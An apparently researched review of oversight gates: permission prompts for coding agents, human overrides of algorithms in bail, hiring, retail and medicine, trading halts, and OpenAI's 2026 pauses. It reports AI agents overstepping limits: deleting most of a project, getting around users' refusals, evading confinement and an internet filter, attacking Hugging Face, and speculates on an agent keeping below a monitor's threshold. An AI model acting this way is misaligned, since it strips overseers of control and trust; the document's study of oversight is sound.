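Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can touch. Sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and the software then asks to repeat the command outside the sandbox. The paper found that repeated requests of this kind push people to turn the sandbox off. In another case, a user had a sensible reason to switch off protection against deletion, which was to let an agent clear out duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that reason had passed, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

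Salerno and colleagues asked people directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. These are some of the ways the 107 said they handle requests (the answers overlap):

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
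| I look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The interviews explain the last row. One person worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after noticing that the requests were all similar, and also said there were too many to go through. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Someone with three hours to deliver work said they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result.

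Some interviewees paid less attention to approval requests because they had put the agent in a sandbox. This can be reasonable, since approving a request unread does little harm if the agent can reach only disposable files. But a request to leave the sandbox looks much like the earlier ones, so operators may approve it unread too.

People also look more closely at requests that seem risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Yet leaked secrets, which can't be made secret again, made up 17% of the harmful operations in the incident reports. Although 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, a prompt to run a build script doesn't show that the script will read a password file.

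If people approve because they are tired or running late, their approvals are poor evidence of what they want. Salerno and colleagues warn against systems that learn from past clicks which requests to approve automatically. Such a system could permanently approve a type of request that someone accepted only because they were rushed.

We can't estimate how common any of this is from the incident reports or the interviews. People rarely complain publicly when a careful refusal saves their files or a careless approval does no damage. The 105 reports are 36% of the total, but that share doesn't measure how often review fails. The similarity between the 28% of reports that involved automatic approval and the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks off doesn't show that the checks make no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and the people who write them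 don't always mention their settings.

The survey has the opposite weakness, because it relies on people's descriptions of their own attention. In it, 70.1% of participants said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The participants were volunteers, who may have had stronger opinions than most people, and the researchers had no logs to check their answers against.

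A refusal in an approval log can also look like a gate that worked, even if the agent later got around it. One interviewee, who was debugging with the coding agent Codex, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had set.

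## Field studies of overrides and hard stops

Researchers can tell from a log that an operator overrode a system, but not what would have happened otherwise. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. The same problem arises in hiring, where a manager who rejects an applicant never learns how long that person would have stayed in the job.

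Comparing only observed outcomes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a judge jails the most dangerous of the defendants whom an algorithm rates as safe. The rest behave well after release, and the algorithm looks better than it is because its worst mistakes are missing from the data.

### Estimating what would have happened

The cleanest solution is to choose at random whose decision takes effect. A retailer can do this by following its managers' decisions in some randomly chosen shops and its software's in the rest.

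Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, depending on who is on shift. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, and 12% of those released get into trouble before trial. A second releases 80%, of whom 13% get into trouble, and a third releases 90%, of whom 14% do. Extending the line suggests that 15% would get into trouble if everyone were released. For every 100 defendants, that means 15 cases of trouble, compared with 12.6 among the 90 people the third judge releases. About 2.4 of the ten people that judge jails would therefore have gotten into trouble, so the judge jails more than seven people needlessly to prevent two or three cases. The estimate depends on the line staying straight up to 100%, which is a safer assumption if some judges release nearly everyone.

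A rule change can also create two comparable groups. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article on the research, that decisions changed even where the algorithm's risk predictions did not. This design measures how much a recommendation changes people's decisions, but not whether it improves them.

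Where none of this is possible, researchers can compare people who override often with people who rarely do. If people override only when they have information the system lacks, those who override more often should get better results on similar cases.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) made this last kind of comparison at 15 firms that recruited for the same type of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test of skills, personality and responses to job situations rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could choose anyone.

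The test itself seems to have been useful. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, and people hired with its help stayed about 25% longer. The longer stays matter because half of the completed stays in this job lasted 99 days or less, and the first weeks were paid training.

When a manager hired someone, the researchers counted one exception for each better-rated applicant left without a job. They then divided the exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made. For example, suppose a manager fills two jobs from four green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones, and hires one of each. Three greens are left without a job, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, so the exception rate is three-eighths. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%.

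Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were about 6% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers all resembled those at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at a firm whose managers all resembled those at the 90th.

Managers who make many exceptions might be poor judges of people, even when they choose among green applicants, in which case their exceptions would reflect the problem rather than cause it. But the researchers could also observe some of the rejected options, because managers sometimes passed over applicants and then hired them in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and yellows who had been passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer. Greens who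 had been passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

The managers may have been selecting for something other than how long workers would stay. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The data are also limited because they include hires but not offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The main result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

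These findings suggest that a good share of the exceptions came from mistakes or bias, but not that the best number of exceptions is zero. The job was simple, and an interview for it may reveal little that the test misses.

### Bail judges who depart from an algorithm

Bail hearings are a better test because the law gives the judge a single aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied a large American city where judges had to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant from a few facts, such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended release or detention. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases.

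The 62 judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. Over 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they released 54% of the people the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

A strict judge will have fewer released defendants who misbehave simply because fewer are free. To avoid rewarding strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

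difference = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate if it released the same share of defendants)

Both rates count misconduct among released defendants only. The judge's rate comes directly from court records. The researchers got the algorithm's rate by extending the line across judges, as in the example above, and repeating this for groups of defendants below different risk scores. The difference is zero for a judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier but prefers to release fewer people.

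On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The claim that experienced judges did worse than chance rests on a comparison of two misconduct rates. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the jailed defendants were on average slightly less risky than the released ones. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points either way, and the 69% has one of about 28 points, so the claim about chance is much less certain than the claim about the algorithm.

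The 90% also depends on the extrapolation. Without any assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The share was still 87% or more when the researchers took a more cautious approach, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowing for any behaviour among the remaining defendants. It also changed little when they counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

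### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override less often. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Angelova and colleagues therefore looked at how each group used the information available to it.

The researchers first built models that imitated the judges' decisions, using only the facts that the algorithm had. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes the same technique, judgmental bootstrapping, as a way to apply a salesperson's pricing habits consistently. The imitations of the better and worse judges performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed their imitation, while the worse ones did worse than theirs. The difference between the two groups must therefore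 come mostly from how they used facts that the algorithm didn't use.

Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a written report that contained those facts, including the details of the charge, the defendant's address and warnings from court staff. The worse judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people whom staff had flagged for aggravating factors, even though those factors predicted misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

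The better judges also required supervision, drug treatment and no contact with victims more often, while the worse ones relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage came from these conditions rather than from better overrides in deciding whom to release. That part of the advantage would still be a benefit of human judgment.

### Merchants who overrule a stocking tool

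In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a chain that sells replacement car parts and uses software to recommend which products to keep in which stores. The chain's merchants, who manage the product range, could override the software. For each of 4,397 products, the chain followed the software in a random 15% of its stores and the merchant in the rest, so the researchers could observe the profits from both decisions without extrapolating.

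Letting merchants override the software reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones.

This is likely because the software learns from past sales, and a new part has few. But a merchant may know that a car model is popular and that the first cars sold will soon need new brakes. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record probably contains most of what the merchant knows, so an override adds mainly noise.

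This suggests letting merchants override only where the record is short, which could limit their discretion to a small part of the range. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the forecasts that go into the software. Only 521 of the 17,476 products, or 3%, were in the growth stage, although new products may be disproportionately important to the business.

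### A faulty score in child welfare

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a system that was not working as intended, unlike those used for hiring, bail and stocking decisions. Workers on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county's records contain hundreds of pieces of data about the people involved, too many to weigh properly in every case, so the county introduced a tool that turns them into a single risk score. County guidelines strongly encouraged an investigation when the score was among the highest.

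For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. The researchers could work out the correct scores, so they could study how workers responded to errors without planting any. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Access to other information probably helped, because it gave workers something to check the score against. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the miscalculated inputs concerned families' earlier involvement with child welfare, and workers could look up the correct history in the county's systems. They also had the caller's account.

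The workers may not have realised that the software was broken, since anyone who forms their own view of a case will disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one. Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about the child. The study therefore shows that workers resisted the tool's calculation errors, but not that they made the right decision for each family.

### What a supervisor adds

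Requiring a supervisor's consent to an override adds a second approval gate. Suppose workers propose 100 overrides, 60 of them right, and the supervisor allows 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the 64 that go ahead, 48 are right. The gate raises the share of right overrides from 60% to 75%, but it also blocks 12 right ones. If the supervisor can't tell right from wrong and refuses half, the share stays at 60% and more of the system's errors go uncorrected. The supervisor often has little information beyond the reason the worker gives, which may not be the real one.

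Requiring consent also makes an override more trouble, which discourages people from acting on a weak hunch but may discourage good overrides too. In Allegheny County, workers still resisted wrong scores despite the extra trouble.

Supervisors can also push decisions in one direction. In the city with the bail algorithm, court staff could recommend that the judge override it if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. A change in June 2017 stopped a similar tool used by American immigration officers from recommending release. Afterwards, officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Supervisors may have to answer for a release that goes badly, but they are rarely held responsible for an unnecessary detention.

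### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2020, Poly and colleagues found a range of 46% to 96%.

These figures are as hard to interpret as approval rates. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Some alerts are mistaken. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a 2022–2023 pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners, 16 of 243 alerts were false because the patient's data were incomplete.

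If doctors dismiss soft stops, a hospital can try a block. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one at two Philadelphia hospitals for orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taken together, the drugs make serious bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but only by a deliberately inconvenient route. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could either enter one particular reason, preventing a type of pneumonia, or bypass the software by phoning the pharmacist.

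The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist called to warn them about the combination. They counted a case as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

| | Block | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
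| Patients with an important treatment delay | 4 | none reported |

The block worked about four times as well by this measure. But it delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months. The board had first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously help that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

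At the usual success rate, clinicians would have dropped the drug after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the block stopped about 85 more orders. One treatment was delayed for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which can't be determined from a count of orders. The ten-minute limit may also make the block look more effective than it was, because a clinician who reordered the drug after fifteen minutes counted as a success.

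Some of the stopped orders were probably correct. Penn Medicine estimated that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The screen accepted only one reason for going ahead, so anyone with a different reason had to know to call the pharmacist. A longer list of reasons would have let more patients get both drugs in time, but would also have given clinicians in a hurry more boxes to tick to get past the stop.

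The same team tested a gentler measure for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers. In Strom, Schinnar and colleagues' *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, while the control group saw an ordinary passive warning. Requiring a response did not reduce prescribing of the combination. The two trials involved different drugs, so the comparison is imperfect, but they suggest that the nearly hard stop was effective because it was difficult to get past, not because it required an extra click.

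In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence on hard stops. Most of the studies reported better prescribing or health, but some also reported delayed care and staff working around the block. A hard stop therefore suits a drug combination that is almost never right, at a hospital where someone can lift the block within minutes. If some patients need the combination, being able to lift the block quickly matters as much as having it.

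### When overrides add value

People add most when they have relevant information that the system lacks, as merchants seem to with new products. They also have to use it well, which most of the bail judges didn't. It also helps if the information is specific. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 sales forecasts that people could adjust. Forecasts largely avoid the problem of unseen outcomes, because a firm can compare both the software's figure and the adjusted one with later sales. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially if the cut was large. Perhaps people raise forecasts out of general optimism but make a large cut only when they know something definite, such as the loss of a big customer.

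Overrides are also valuable when a system makes errors that people can recognise. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention software that set prices by tracking competitors and asked $23 million for a textbook. They also mention a failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who looked at those prices would have stopped them. This is a reason to keep a person in charge even if their everyday overrides do harm, but a firm could hold only extreme prices for approval, without letting that person change ordinary ones.

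Feedback is harder to arrange, because people see only some of their mistakes. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but can't learn whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, these judges released about five percentage points fewer unrelated defendants, although another judge had usually made the original release decision. The worse judges accounted for this drop, and misconduct rates among their defendants did not detectably improve.

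Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a contested election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake. Operators who wrongly override the system have no such protection, so some may follow recommendations they have good reason to reject.

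The hiring managers mostly didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues propose telling managers more about how their hires turned out, or tying their pay to those results, but neither idea has been tested in that setting. Managers would still not learn how the rejected applicants would have done. An organisation could fill that gap by letting the system's choice stand in a small random share of low-risk cases, as the car-parts chain did in 15% of its stores.

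Giving the right to override only to people who use it well would be difficult, because it is hard to tell who they are. Skill did persist among the bail judges, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with more than three years of data, Angelova and colleagues found most of the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to say reliably who was good. A firm with five reviewers and a few hundred overrides would have much less data.

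## Trading halts and other stops of running systems

Stock exchanges stop running systems thousands of times a year, whereas few organisations have enough overrides to learn much from them. American exchanges paused trading in individual stocks 10,763 times in 2025, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The committee represents the exchanges and administers the rules for these pauses, known as "limit up-limit down" or LULD. Programs place many of the orders in these markets, so a pause interrupts automated systems as well as people.

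These pauses are easier to study than most stops because they follow published rules and have exact start and end times. Exchanges also record every order and trade, so researchers can see how quickly prices settled. But a pause happens only when a price is already moving fast, so paused stocks will usually be more volatile afterwards than other stocks, even if the pause helped.

### A five-minute pause, step by step

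For example, shares in a large company might have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes when many people start selling them.

1. The exchanges' data systems set a price band of 5% on either side of the average, from $23.75 to $26.25. Nobody may trade outside it. The band follows the average, but only when the average has moved by at least 1%.
2. The selling pushes the lowest price at which anyone offers the share down to $23.75. This starts a 15-second "limit state". If buyers accept all the offers at that price, or the sellers cancel them, trading carries on.
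3. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies to every American exchange. Traders can still enter and cancel orders, but no trades take place.
4. The listing exchange then tries to reopen with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. That price has to lie between $22.56, which is 5% below the band, and $26.25.
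5. If no price in that range works, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the bottom of the range to about $21.38. It keeps extending and widening until the auction succeeds. After the first ten minutes, it can reopen as soon as the orders balance.

The LULD Plan website describes the first three steps, and the New York Stock Exchange's 2017 guide, *Amendment 12 Overview*, describes the auction. Smaller companies' shares generally have bands of 10%.

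The 15-second wait prevents most pauses. In 2025, only 11.1% of limit states led to a pause. The number of pauses also depends on the band's starting price. NYSE reports that unnecessary pauses fell by about 75% after the exchanges changed that price for shares that open without a trade.

Until 2017, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not yet reopened. The amendment in Federal Register (2017) made them wait. The SEC, the American securities regulator, says the extensions allow time to attract offsetting orders, which in this example means orders to buy.

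### Why a halt might help or harm

A share's price can fall far below its value because a program is faulty, or because people are selling only to get out before everyone else does. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare the second case to a bank run. They call circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading after a large price move, the standard tool against such runs. A halt gives buyers time to notice that the share is cheap, and gives firms time to check their software and find cash to cover losses. Circuit breakers may also help before a halt begins, because they limit the risk that buyers in a falling market take of trading with someone who has worse news.

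The main objection to trading halts is that they don't remove people's reasons for selling. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that halts only postpone large price swings. People who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in theory that this rush can push the price towards the level that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. If the halt will close both a main market and a smaller one, some traders move to the smaller market beforehand, and prices there swing more.

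*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models halts of the whole market. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. While the market is open, they can manage the risk by selling some shares whenever the price drops. During a halt they can't sell, and a further fall in value could leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to cut their borrowing before the halt by selling to more pessimistic investors, who will pay less. The closer the market gets to the threshold for a halt, the more the pessimists' opinion determines the price.

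As a rough illustration, suppose the market stands at $95 and the pessimists would pay $90. Some bad news reduces what the shares are worth by $1 and raises the chance of a halt from 10% to 30%. A halt would lower the price by about another $5, so the 20-point increase in its probability lowers the price by a further $1. The price falls by $2 in total, twice the loss in the shares' worth, and this makes a halt even more likely.

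In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the rule lowers share prices and makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price. A halt harms investors who trade to share risk, but it can make investors better off overall when much of the trading is irrational speculation. All of these effects should be weaker for a five-minute pause than for a halt that lasts the rest of the day, because less can happen while investors are unable to trade.

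### China in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. According to MIT Sloan, the authorities abandoned it after only four days, and it halted trading on two of them, 4 and 7 January. On both days the market reopened after the first halt and fell past the 7% threshold within minutes.

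Anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so the moment trading resumed, because only two percentage points separated the first halt from the second. American rules leave a wider gap, halting the market after a 7% fall and again at 13%. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* lists four market-wide halts in March 2020, the first since 1997. The fall did not reach 13% on any of those days.

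Wang, Kim and colleagues studied prices and traders' behaviour on the two days and concluded that the breakers failed (*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, 2025). The episode looks like a magnet effect, but Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, and two days can't show how far they would have fallen without a circuit breaker.

### Two studies that disagree

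Single-stock pauses provide far more cases, but the two most detailed studies reach opposite conclusions about whether they calm trading.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used records from the Nasdaq exchange. The details come from their 2017 working paper of the same title, so some published figures may differ. Of 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, they kept the 195 with enough trading before and after. They compared these with 1,755 sharp price moves in the same stocks between January 2009 and May 2010, before the pause rule existed. For each pause and each earlier move, they measured how trading changed relative to an hour beforehand, then took the difference between the two changes.

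The pauses helped traders find a price. Traders later cancelled about 70% of the orders they placed during a pause, compared with more than 80% in normal times, which suggests that these orders reflected what people were really willing to pay. But once trading resumed, volatility was about twice as high as after the earlier moves, and it stayed high for about half an hour. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, was about 20% wider for an hour, which made trading more expensive. Volatility and spreads were already higher before the pause began, as the magnet effect predicts. But traders also had about 25% more orders waiting near the current price then, which fits the argument that a pause rule protects people who trade against a price move.

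The comparison may make pauses look worse than they are, because the paused stocks may have had bigger shocks. For most of the period, the rule paused a stock only after a 10% move, but the comparison included earlier moves of more than 5%.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, compared shares that pause after smaller percentage moves with shares that pause after larger ones, rather than comparing different periods. They studied the 500 most valuable listings on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. The exchange sets its trigger in yen, in steps that depend on the share price. For example, if a share at 990 yen pauses after a 15-yen move and one at 1,010 yen pauses after a 30-yen move, the first needs to move only about 1.5% and the second about 3%, although the companies may be otherwise alike. If shares with the smaller trigger pause more often and are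 calmer afterwards, the pauses are probably the reason.

| | Nasdaq | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses studied | 195 | about 77,500 |
| Price move that triggers a pause | 5–10% within five minutes | 1.5–3% from the last price |
| When they happen | During trading | Mostly at the morning opening |
| Length | Five minutes | Three minutes (median) |
| Volatility over the next half-hour | About twice as high | About 31% lower |
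| Spread | About 20% wider | Narrower by 0.08 percentage points |

A plain comparison of paused and unpaused shares in Tokyo would have shown the opposite, because turbulent shares pause more often.

Individual orders show how the pauses worked. Toyota closed at 6,309 yen on 12 March 2020, and the orders waiting at nine o'clock the next morning would have opened it at 5,850. The exchange kept trading paused while it widened the permitted price range three times, and new orders raised the price to 5,926 by the time the share opened at 9:09. Across all the morning pauses, new orders reversed about 14% of the initial price move. Pauses helped less when shares were volatile or prices had been falling, which are the conditions that cause the most alarm.

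Both studies could be right, because they make different comparisons. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that doesn't, so their figures include any rush to trade before the trigger. Kasahara and Yamada compare days under the same rule, so their estimate leaves out any harm the rule does by making traders generally nervous. They found no sign of a rush before the trigger, known as a magnet effect, but most of their pauses began at the opening, before anyone could trade ahead of the halt. They also dropped cases in which a share paused again within half an hour, which could hide some failures, though pauses later in the morning are rare.

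The Tokyo study is the better evidence on what a short pause does once it starts, at least for large companies and small price moves. It is much less informative about a sudden 10% fall in the middle of the day, for which the Nasdaq study is more relevant despite its weaker comparison. The Operating Committee's 2025 report found no need to recalibrate the bands, but it counts halts and doesn't estimate what would have happened without them, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

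### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital ran a faulty program with nothing to stop it. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A botched update had switched on an old, defective function that Knight had left in it. The program no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more of the smaller ones.

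Knight Capital's trading program sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That is about $10 million for every minute the program ran, although Knight didn't know the full loss until it had sold the shares it had bought by mistake. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

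Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. A person who has to diagnose a fault while it is costing millions can easily choose the wrong remedy. Stopping the program first would have given staff time to find the right one.

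A halt based on share prices is a poor defence against this kind of fault, because the clearest symptom was the number of orders. The program sent about 19,000 orders for each customer order. At that average rate, even a generous limit of 1,000 per customer order would have stopped it in under two and a half minutes. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, interprets the regulator's order to mean that the regulator expects firms to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

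### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 the AI company OpenAI stopped some of its own systems several times. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a pause in internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had got around restrictions meant to confine it and taken actions that looked acceptable one at a time but added up to something its users hadn't allowed. OpenAI's tests before release had missed this behaviour.

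Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a reasonable first check, but OpenAI built the safeguards in response to the same kinds of incident, so it doesn't show how they would handle a new kind. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how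 many there were, how long the pause lasted, or what the company lost by pausing.

A second pause followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to an incident in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Work resumed in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many Astra jobs stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

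The September pause was broader, covering all other training, testing and running of OpenAI's most capable models that involved tools such as web access. The Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026) traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, September 2026) linked it instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident additional safeguards were in place. It doesn't appear to have published a cost for this pause or the August one, so outsiders can't weigh the delay against the harm the pauses may have prevented.

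### What carries over from markets to AI systems

Exchanges let traders keep placing orders during a pause, and in both studies those orders helped correct the price. An operator who stops an AI agent similarly needs something to examine, such as a record of what the agent has done so far. OpenAI's monitor works this way. In the experiments on delays, people likewise gained more from a wait with a relevant task than from a wait alone.

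The rule that makes every exchange wait for the listing exchange also has a counterpart for agents that work on the same files. If an operator stops only one agent, the others may change the project before it resumes, or one of them may carry out the action that caused the alarm.

Exchanges publish the exact conditions for ending a halt, whereas OpenAI's condition in September was its own confidence. A measurable condition would be easier for outsiders to check and harder for a hurried company to loosen. But announcing a precise trigger in advance could cause a rush to act before the pause, as it can in markets. Programmers who expect a freeze on Friday may push out risky changes on Thursday. An agent that knows its monitor's threshold might also keep its work just below it, which is more plausible now that OpenAI has described a model working around its restrictions. Nobody seems to have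 measured either effect.

The calming effect found in Tokyo is less likely to carry over to paused agents, because it depends on prices. A trader who thinks a paused share is too cheap can make money by placing a buy order, and thousands of people may be looking to do so. Nobody profits in this way from finding the mistake in a paused agent's work, so a company has to assign someone to look for it and give them time.

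Prices also provide a trigger that everyone can see and a quick measure of what happened next. An AI company has to judge from a model's actions whether something is wrong, and it may take weeks to learn whether a stop was necessary. OpenAI can't estimate the effect of its company-wide pauses as researchers did for Tokyo, because there have been only a few and it has nothing to compare them with. It could estimate the effect of pausing single sessions, which happens much more often, by publishing how many sessions its monitor stopped, how often users let the work continue, and how often they were right to.

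## Experiments on the sense of control

Most of the evidence so far concerns outcomes, such as how many errors people catch or how quickly a price settles. Whether a gate also makes its operator feel in control is a separate question. In Yan's experiment, for example, people felt about equally in control under three permission designs, although some designs protected them better than others. Psychologists have studied this feeling more directly, mostly in experiments with keypresses, tones and simple simulators.

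### Ratings and intervals

In a typical trial, a participant presses a key and a tone sounds one second later. The participant then holds down the space bar for as long as the gap seemed to last, which might be 0.9 seconds, and rates how much control they felt over the tone on a scale from 1 to 100. On other trials, the computer starts the sequence while the participant only watches and listens. The gap is still one second, but the participant might hold the bar for 1.05 seconds. This difference of 0.15 seconds is called temporal binding, and researchers usually interpret a larger difference as a stronger sense of agency.

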